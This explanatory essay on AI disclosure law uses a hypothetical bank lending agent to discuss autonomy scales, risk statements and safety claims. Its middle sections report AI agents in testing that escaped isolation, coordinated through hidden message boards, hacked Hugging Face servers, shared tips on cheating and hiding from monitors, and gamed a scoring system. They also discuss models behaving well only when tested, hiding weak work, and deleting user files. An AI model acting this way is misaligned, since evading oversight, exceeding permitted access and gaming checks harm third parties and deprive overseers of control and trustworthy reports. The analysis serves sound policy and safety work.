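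The letter gives the source of each figure because the applicant may need to correct a mistake at the credit register as well as at the bank. It offers human review separately from correction, since someone with an accurate file may still have a good explanation for what it shows. It leaves out the scorecard's points because they would help her less than the three conditions do.

To write a letter explaining why an AI agent refused an application, a bank must be able to rerun the application on the same version of the agent, and to do so again if the applicant later complains. Colorado will require deployers to record which version they used and keep that record for three years. But a version number is of little use if the model developer has since switched the model off.

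## Stating how autonomous a system is

According to Ms Berger's refusal letter, no member of staff took part in the decision. That statement covers only her application, but a bank thinking of buying the lending agent, or a regulator supervising that bank, needs to know how much the agent generally does on its own.

### Autonomy and the things people confuse it with

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement. Autonomy is distinct from capability, which is what the system can do, and from automation, which means only that a machine does a task. It is also distinct from permissions, which are the data and tools the system may use.

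The lending agent is equally capable of assessing a 3,000-euro application and a 20,000-euro one. It automates both assessments and has permission to read the credit register for both. But it is autonomous only on the smaller loan, because a loan officer decides the larger one.

In Feng and colleagues' more extreme examples, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day with nobody watching has a lot of autonomy, while an agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking its user what to do has little. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for companies, makes a similar distinction, in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine how much autonomy a company allows it.

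A company can't work out an agent's autonomy from its test scores, because the bank that chose the 5,000-euro limit could have chosen 500 or 50,000 for the same agent.

### What the driving levels tell a driver

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. The best-known scale today is the six-level one for cars in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE, an association of engineers. The table gives SAE's name for each level and a plain description based on those from the US road safety regulator (NHTSA) and the web page *Driving Automation Definitions*.

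| Level | SAE's name | Who drives and who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person does both. The car may give warnings or brief emergency help. |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person does both. The car helps with either steering or speed. |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The person does both. The car helps with steering and speed. |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system does both, but the person must take over when it asks. |
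| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system does both within a limited area. Nobody has to take over to keep the car safe. |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system does both and can reach any destination. |

These levels work well as a disclosure because each one defines what the person in the driver's seat has to do. At level 2 she has to watch the road, however well the car seems to be steering. A developer also has to state a feature's operational design domain, which is where and when it is meant to work, such as in motorway traffic jams or in one neighbourhood in good weather. According to *Driving Automation Definitions*, a developer that states both the level and the domain "makes a promise to the public" about the feature. A driver can act on that promise, and a court can hold the developer to it.

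J3016 assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can have cruise control at level 1 and a traffic-jam feature at level 3. The level also describes the role that the feature's designers expect a person to play, regardless of what that person does. Someone who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. This is a sensible rule for deciding who is responsible, but it means that the level doesn't show how well people supervise the system in practice.

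### Tesla's "Autopilot"

From May 2021, Tesla advertised driver assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Its website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, however, the features were at SAE level 2, so the driver had to pay attention the whole time.

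California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla in November 2023 over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Two years later, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, permanently staying the manufacturing suspension and giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing in time and kept both licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

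Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling on 13 February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision*. It argues that the DMV presented no evidence that any Californian was actually confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that the features need supervision. The argument has some force for the names, since airline pilots don't leave the cockpit when they switch on an autopilot. It is much weaker for the sentence about the driver's seat, which is a plain statement about who has to act and describes a level 4 or 5 system.

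The DMV relied on rules against misleading advertising, and its decision came more than four and a half years after the advertisements began. If the law had required the words "Level 2: you must watch the road" beside the product name, buyers would have seen the correction on the first day.

### Scales for AI agents

None of the five laws compared at the start appears to prescribe such a scale for AI. The EU's AI Act comes closest in its wording, defining an AI system as one designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy" (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), but the definition has no numbered levels. The thresholds in the four American laws don't depend on autonomy. For example, an agent can materially influence a decision in Colorado's sense with or without a person's approval.

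Researchers have proposed plenty of scales, though. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps when asked, or makes suggestions. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work. The user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over directly. |
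| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision. The user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

If the bank's loan officers are the users, they are approvers for large loans and more or less observers for small ones, so the lending agent has two levels at once. The bank can state a level for each function, as SAE does. It is harder to place the applicant, who neither directs the agent nor approves its work but has the most to lose from its decision.

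Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give a working copy of its agent to an independent body, such as a government institute, nonprofit evaluator or company, along with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run private tests and then issue a digital certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment.

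To find an agent's autonomy level, Feng and colleagues suggest first giving it a task with no help. If it succeeds, it is at level 5. If it fails, testers let a user approve or reject its actions, then offer advice, and so on, until it reaches a set success rate. This works for an agent that stops and waits whenever it needs approval. But an agent can also fail alone because it is bad at the task, so the test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate from autonomy. Such an agent could get a low autonomy level while its owner lets it run all day unsupervised, and that is what a reader of the certificate would most want to know.

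A certificate for the lending agent would also go to the software firm, but the bank sets the loan limit. If the bank raised the limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros, the agent would decide on much larger loans alone, even though the software had not changed.

Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) is meant to help courts decide who pays when an agent causes harm. It borrows from British law on automated vehicles, under which the person in the car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The brief proposes five levels based on how wide an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what tools it can reach. Under its approach, liability shifts towards developers as users lose control, but users always keep some, because people who expected to escape liability might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly.

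The brief is inconsistent about where responsibility begins to shift from users to developers. Its summary puts the start at levels 3 and 4, but a later passage leaves responsibility with users up to level 3. The difference would affect who pays. A developer with an agent near the boundary would want to describe it as level 3 in court and as fully autonomous in advertisements. Tesla's case concerned overstated autonomy, but a liability scale would also give companies a reason to understate it.

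### How much autonomy people give agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked for customers before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The time that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A company could truthfully publish either the median or the much longer figure, and the two would give readers opposite impressions of how autonomous the agent is.

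The long runs grew steadily longer, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were only part of the reason, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a figure that rose above 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

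The researchers interpret this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though they acknowledge that experienced users may instead be attempting harder tasks that need more correction. If the researchers' interpretation is right, a count of approvals alone would understate how closely experienced users supervise the system.

They also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions overall, 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude did the classifying and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where a user can often check the work by running the program. A loan officer can't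 check a decision that quickly, because a bad loan may take two years to go wrong, so a bank would have to measure its own staff's involvement.

### Where a single number fails

Suppose the bank lets the lending agent pay out small loans itself, a job previously done by a payments clerk. The model is the same and loan officers are still observers, so the agent stays at level 5 for small loans on Feng and colleagues' scale. But a fraudster who deceives it now gets the money within minutes. The agent might get a higher number on Interface's scale, which also considers access to tools. A reader couldn't tell from that number whether the agent had gained new powers or lost some of its supervision.

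A number based on the user's role is also misleading when the user approves everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues warn of this rubber-stamping at level 4 but leave open how to prevent it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That could be reasonable, as most requests are harmless. But when the company hired 1,053 testers and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each person's session, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

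The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change that replaces most approval requests with a software check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, these limitations do not easily explain the decline over a session, and there is no obvious reason why officers reviewing loan files would avoid it. How a request is presented also seems to matter, because users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them but only 3% of its requests to take single actions.

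In August 2026, the software check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. An action can now count as "reviewed" even if no person saw it. A statement about a product's autonomy that was correct in July could therefore have been wrong in September, even if the model had not changed. Developers and deployers need to date these statements and specify whether the reviewer is a person.

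The same ambiguity appears when an agent starts other agents. Feng and colleagues count an AI agent as a "user" if it makes the request, which makes sense to an engineer describing how the parts fit together. Suppose the lending agent asks a second agent to read payslips and corrects its work every few seconds. The second agent is then at level 2, with its user as a collaborator, even though no person is involved. A customer who read "level 2" would probably assume that a person was working with the agent.

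Delegation distorts running times too. If an agent works alone for an hour, its longest unattended run is an hour, but if it splits the same work among ten agents that finish in six minutes, the figure falls to six minutes, even though the agents did just as much unattended work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives delegation its own level. At A3 on its scale, an agent carries out consequential actions alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also hand some of its authority to other agents. A reader can learn from the level that an agent can delegate, but not how many agents there are or what they may do.

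### The lending agent's autonomy profile

A cautious bank might write this:

> Our lending agent operates at Level 3 autonomy. Appropriate human oversight is in place at all times.

The bank hasn't named a scale. An agent at level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale regularly consults a person, while one at A3 on the scale just described acts without asking. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes another scale in its survey of the field, which runs from systems that can do a single automated task to systems that can do every task without oversight. The lending agent would be near the bottom of that scale because it only handles loans, even though nobody oversees its refusals.

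A profile would instead state separately what the agent may do without approval, how long it runs unattended, how much of its work people review, how much it can spend, and what it can access. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) partly does this. It scores seven aspects of an agent's behaviour from 0 to 5, with separate scores for when the agent is working on a user's task and when it is idle, and treats the full set of scores as the meaningful result.

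The obvious drawback is length. A driver can remember "level 2", and nobody will remember a page of figures. But driving is one task with one person in the driver's seat, whereas companies use agents for almost anything, and the people reading about them have different decisions to make. The bank can still open with a sentence that anyone can remember:

> As of 1 December 2026, the lending agent decides on loans of up to 5,000 euros alone. For larger loans, it makes a recommendation and a loan officer decides. The figures that follow are for September to November 2026. The agent made 9,000 decisions on small loans without staff seeing the applications first. Staff later re-examined 450 of those decisions, chosen at random, and changed 18. Officers decided 3,000 applications for larger loans, spending a median of six minutes on each, and followed the agent's recommendation on 2,850. We also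 gave them 60 test files in which the recommendation contained a serious mistake, and they caught the mistake in 39. The longest time with no staff on duty was 62 hours, from Friday at 18:00 to Monday at 8:00. The agent can approve up to 400,000 euros in any 24 hours, after which it passes all applications to staff. It can read applications, the credit register and applicants' accounts with us, and it can write to applicants and phone employers. It cannot pay out money or change its own limits. It can start up to three other agents at a time to read documents, but they cannot decide on loans or contact anyone.

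A regulator can use these numbers to estimate how many of the 9,000 decisions staff would have changed if they had re-examined them all. Staff changed 4% of the decisions they did re-examine, so the estimate is about 360, with a range of 200 to 520 allowing for chance in the sample. The regulator can also calculate from the spending limit and the weekend hours that the agent could approve up to 1.2 million euros before anyone came back to work.

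Officers followed 95% of the recommendations, which could mean that the agent is good or that the officers are inattentive. The planted files help distinguish between these explanations. They take some staff time, and officers may become more careful once they know about the test, which the bank would welcome.

The bank should not publish the whole profile, because a fraudster could exploit knowing that nobody is on duty until Monday and how much the agent can lend in the meantime. Applicants mainly need the opening sentences, which tell them whether a person will decide on their loan. The regulator should get all of it. The software firm can't write most of the profile, but it can tell the bank which limits the agent enforces and which the bank has to enforce itself.

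The officers missed 21 of the 60 planted mistakes. A bank that knows this has to say, when it lists the agent's risks, that human approval will let some bad decisions through.

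## Stating known risks

The bank planted 60 mistakes to test its loan officers, who missed 21 of them. Without that test, it could have truthfully said that it knew of no problem with its human review. Laws on AI risk mostly require companies to state the risks that they know about or could foresee, so what they must disclose depends largely on what counts as knowing.

### What "known" can mean

Suppose the lending agent makes more mistakes with self-employed applicants, whose income varies from month to month. The software firm might have seen this happen at a customer's bank, or only in a test. It might have no such evidence, though anyone with experience of lending would expect irregular incomes to cause trouble. Or it might have planned a test for this and dropped it because a bad result would be hard to explain to buyers.

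In the everyday sense, a firm knows of a risk only if it has seen the mistakes. A test result is evidence, but it supports a prediction about the bank only if the test files resemble the bank's. A risk is foreseeable if a competent firm should have expected it, whether or not this firm did. A firm that dropped the test can truthfully write "we are not aware of any problems with self-employed applicants", which would probably reassure a buyer more than the test result would have.

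An engineer may notice a problem that the person writing the risk statement never hears about. The writer then omits it honestly, but the company may still be liable, because the law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in their work.

### Four duties to state risks

| Duty | What the company must state | Main reader |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks | Deployer |
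| California SB 53, transparency reports | Summaries of the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results | Public |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Reports | Severe risks from the most capable models, with test results and uncertainties | The EU's AI Office |
| Colorado SB 26-189, developer's documentation | Known limitations, along with intended uses and instructions | Deployer |

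Article 13 requires the most for a system like the lending agent. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the software firm must tell the bank how accurate the agent was in testing, what accuracy to expect, and which known and foreseeable circumstances could change it. The firm must also cover risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A bank using a consumer lending agent on small businesses would be an obvious example. The firm has to state the agent's performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", but that seems appropriate for any system that decides who gets credit.

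SB 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but each developer chooses its tests in its own safety framework. The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before releasing any of the most capable models. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, describe its evaluations and state its assumptions about how others will use the model. Colorado comes closest to requiring only that developers disclose limitations they already know about.

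None of these documents is written for the applicant, who might want to know how often the agent misreads a payslip.

### The duty to warn about products

Courts have for decades argued over what manufacturers "know". In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a US federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker who had developed asbestosis and cancer. It held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so they had to follow the science and test their products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) states more generally that a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal". By that standard, a court would treat the software firm that dropped its test as knowing what the test would have shown.

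This is a better definition of "known" than most AI disclosure laws have, but product liability has two drawbacks. It mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not for harms such as a refused loan. It also works only after someone has been harmed, and only if courts accept that software is a product. A revised EU directive settles that last question for software sold after 9 December 2026, but US states are still testing it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and pleaded negligence and strict liability alongside deceptive practices, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings.

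### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, so it had left off many of the safeguards it applies to released products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead left messages for one another in a program that stored software packages, and used the same program to reach the internet.

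OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the package store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders handling the problem did not realise the board existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

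Over the next few days, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

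After its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used four accounts on other services during the attack. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that models had gone beyond their intended limits at two outside testing partners. On 26 August it released a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a 91-page study. But OpenAI had limited their study to the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out most of a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions the company had given the agents.

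Another incident became public only because independent researchers discovered it. OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. They had made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

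OpenAI explained its silence by calling the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to the full statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

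### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

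Bonta sued under two general California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, perhaps because that law's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risks, and a break-in that injured nobody would be hard to classify as one. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of at least 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $132,500. If it counted each person whom OpenAI misled, the sum could be much larger.

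OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cited the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new framework as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort". His claim about other labs has some support, since Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models hacked real systems during tests.

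No court has yet tested the figures of 80 and 27. They may be based on different definitions of an incident, and readers can't tell from them whether the undisclosed incidents were trivial or serious. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a list of the incidents with their dates and consequences.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI emphasises that its agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package store. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta seems to have the better argument. Nobody could have named the particular flaws in advance, but OpenAI ran the test to find out whether the models could exploit weaknesses in software, and the package store was software they could reach.

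### True statements that mislead

A company can mislead people without writing anything false. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a case about company reports to investors, the US Supreme Court distinguished silence from half-truths. A child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he "had dessert", but is only silent if he doesn't mention it. California's Unfair Competition Law covers half-truths because it applies to true statements that are likely to deceive. Silence is harder to punish, and doing so usually requires proof that the company had a duty to speak.

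OpenAI's account of its monitoring shows how omitting one fact can make a true statement misleading. Before the break-in, OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its leading training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but it was not monitoring the evaluations that led to the break-in. It disclosed both facts in August. If it had disclosed only the first fact in June, the statement would have been true, but most readers would have assumed that someone was monitoring the most dangerous tests.

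Its defence of the wiki silence has a subtler problem, which is that readers need to know how often a risk occurs and how bad it gets in order to judge it. OpenAI had already reported that agents sometimes used the internet in unintended ways, so one could argue that another example added nothing new. But "sometimes" could describe one edit or 15,000. The agents also tried to carry on after the wiki's moderators began deleting their pages, which no one would expect from a general warning about internet use.

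A count of disclosed incidents can be unfair to companies that disclose more. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from recent Anthropic reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. This sevenfold difference may only reflect how much each company published, not how often its models misbehaved. A legal duty with a common definition of an incident would make such counts comparable, but American law does not yet have one that fits these incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. SB 53's category for loss of control, for instance, requires death or injury.

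### Why an honest statement can be wrong

OpenAI's first statement about the break-in, which it labelled preliminary, mistakenly said the agents were searching Hugging Face for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research later read the agents' reasoning and found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. A company that acted on the first explanation would hide its answer keys better without addressing the agents' main reason for the attack.

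A risk figure can also be right for one set-up and badly wrong for another. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A customer who builds an agent on the bare model could therefore face a far higher risk than the published figure for ChatGPT. A published figure can also overstate a customer's risk, because developers often remove safeguards to find out the worst that a model can do.

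Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI found that, during the hacking test, agents frequently reasoned about how to satisfy the scoring system. A model that can do that might also behave well only because it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, but recognises the test in 60% of runs and always behaves well in those. Its misbehaviour rate in the other 40% is then 5%. A developer who honestly reported 2% would understate the risk in real use by more than half.

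A model might also do worse work than it could without saying so, and its written reasoning may not reveal this. Nolan reported that OpenAI found the reasoning of a newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about potential misbehaviour. Developers increasingly use models to look for faults in other models, so a short list of faults might mean either that the new model is safe or that the model checking it held back.

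Test recognition is probably a minor problem for the bank's lending agent, because the software firm can test the agent on old loan applications that look just like new ones. The Hugging Face case has a more relevant finding, that the trouble came mostly from tasks the agents could not do properly. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The equivalent in lending is an application with an unreadable payslip, and a firm that tests only on complete files would never see how the agent handles one.

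### The reward for not looking

A software firm that never tests the agent on self-employed applicants has no bad result to report to buyers, so a duty limited to known risks discourages testing. California's lawsuit may discourage it further, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own research and reports against the company. A lawyer advising another developer might well recommend writing less down. But ignorance gave OpenAI little protection, since Bonta also blames the company for signs it missed.

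Legislators can answer the objection by requiring companies to test, so that a company that doesn't look for risks breaks the law. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for foreseeable risks and test their systems. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

A company can run a test that is too small to find anything. Suppose an AI agent gets 9% of self-employed applicants wrong. A test with 20 of them has a 15% chance of finding no mistakes (0.91^20), while with 200 that chance is practically zero. So a duty to test needs a minimum size, or at least a duty to publish the number of cases. Requiring companies to list the obvious things they have not tested would also help. This takes almost no effort, and a buyer who reads "we have not tested the agent on self-employed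 applicants" can ask for that test.

### How a warning gets lost

A risk that a company has found and stated can still surprise the people it affects. OpenAI had already warned of potential risks when developers reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Some of these developers may never have seen the warning, and others may have thought it too general to act on.

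The lending agent has a longer supply chain, so a warning can get lost in more places. Suppose the model developer finds that its model sometimes makes up a figure when it cannot read a document. The developer describes this to the AI Office in its Model Report, but not in its public report for California, which deals with catastrophic risks. The AI Act requires the developer to give the software firm documentation that helps it understand the model's limitations, but the Act's minimum list for that documentation covers matters such as intended tasks, design and training data, and leaves out test results. So the developer tells the firm that "outputs may be inaccurate if inputs are incomplete". The firm decides that this is true of every model and tells the bank to "verify important outputs", which nobody at the bank can do for loans that the agent decides alone.

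All three companies have been truthful, but an applicant with a blurred payslip may still lose a loan because the agent invented a salary. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, they will require the software firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the firm needs. The bank can ask for something similar in its own contract. The software firm would state whether it tested the finished agent for each limitation the model developer reported, and what it found.

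### The lending agent's risk entry

A cautious software firm might write this for the bank:

> Like all AI systems, the lending agent may occasionally make mistakes. We have tested it extensively and are not aware of any significant risks in normal use. Customers should verify important outputs.

The bank cannot tell from this whether "occasionally" means one application in ten or one in ten thousand. A usable entry gives the number and explains where it came from:

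> In August 2026 we tested version 3.2 of the lending agent on 2,000 applications for loans of up to 5,000 euros, which two German banks had received in 2025. Two loan officers had decided each case from the original documents without seeing the agent's answer, and a third decided if they disagreed. The agent got 60 applications wrong (3%). It refused 38 people whom the officers approved, and approved 22 whom they refused. Allowing for chance, we expect an error rate of 2.3% to 3.8% on similar applications. The agent did worse with self-employed people, getting 18 of 200 wrong (9%, with a likely range of 6% to 14%), mostly because it treated one month's income as the average. The developer of the underlying model warned us that the model sometimes makes up missing figures, so we tested 200 more files with an unreadable payslip. The agent should have passed all of them to staff, but in 11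 files (5.5%, with a likely range of 3% to 10%) it made up an income and decided the case. We also hid instructions to approve the loan in 300 payslips. The agent followed none of them, but up to 1% of such attempts could still succeed, and fraudsters may find better ones. We have not tested applications in languages other than German, loans to businesses, or differences by age or sex. These results apply only to version 3.2.

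The separate figure for self-employed people lets the bank adjust the result to its own customers. The agent got 42 of the other 1,800 applications wrong, or 2.3%. If 30% of the bank's applicants are self-employed, it should expect an overall error rate of about 4.3%, not 3%. The bank's staff re-examined 450 real decisions and changed 4%, which is consistent with either error rate, allowing for chance.

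The 1% comes from a rule of thumb: if a test of *n* cases finds no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The rule assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, but fraudsters will look for tricks the firm did not try, so this is the least reliable number in the entry.

"Wrong" here means that the agent disagreed with experienced officers, who make mistakes too. If the firm counted loan defaults instead, it would miss every wrongful refusal, including Ms Berger's if hers was one, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

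The last paragraph of the entry will worry the bank most. Age and sex are obvious things to test in a lending system, and the admission gives the bank a reason to demand that test before it signs. The 11 invented incomes call for a separate check that stops the agent from deciding when it cannot read a payslip. If the firm adds one, the bank will want to know how often it works.

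## Describing safety measures

Suppose the software firm adds a check for unreadable payslips and tells the bank that the agent "includes a document check". That statement is true once the firm has written the check, even if the check is switched off in the bank's copy of the agent or misses half of the unreadable payslips.

A company can claim that a safety measure exists, that it applied the measure to this system, or that the measure works. A design document is enough to support a claim that a measure exists, but the running system's settings and logs are better evidence that the company applied it. To show that a measure works, someone has to create the problem on purpose and count how often the measure catches it.

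OpenAI did not apply its monitoring of written reasoning in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It had isolated the test environment, but the isolation did not work. In a letter on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure and isolated.

### How a safety framework becomes binding

Frontier developers set out most of their measures in safety frameworks, which were voluntary until recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management by AI companies. It also notes that few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow them, and that the frameworks seldom set the kind of numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power.

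California's SB 53 made these promises enforceable. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe its approach to ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
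3. applying safety measures based on those tests
4. reviewing the tests and measures before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself
5. having third parties assess the risks and whether the measures work
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering
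8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that its own staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The law's penalty of up to $1 million also applies to a developer that breaks its own framework. The ban on misleading statements also covers what the developer says about whether it follows the framework.

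But the ten items are only topics. Each developer decides what to promise under each one, and the law then requires it to keep those promises. The transparency report for each new model must summarise the steps the developer took to fulfil its framework, and this summary covers whether it applied its measures. The statute does not expressly require the report to include test results for those measures. It is also unclear what counts as breaking a framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) pointed out shortly before the law took effect. A public dispute over that question began within six weeks of that date.

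### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The model was the first the company had released as "High" capability in cybersecurity, which roughly means that it could remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking.

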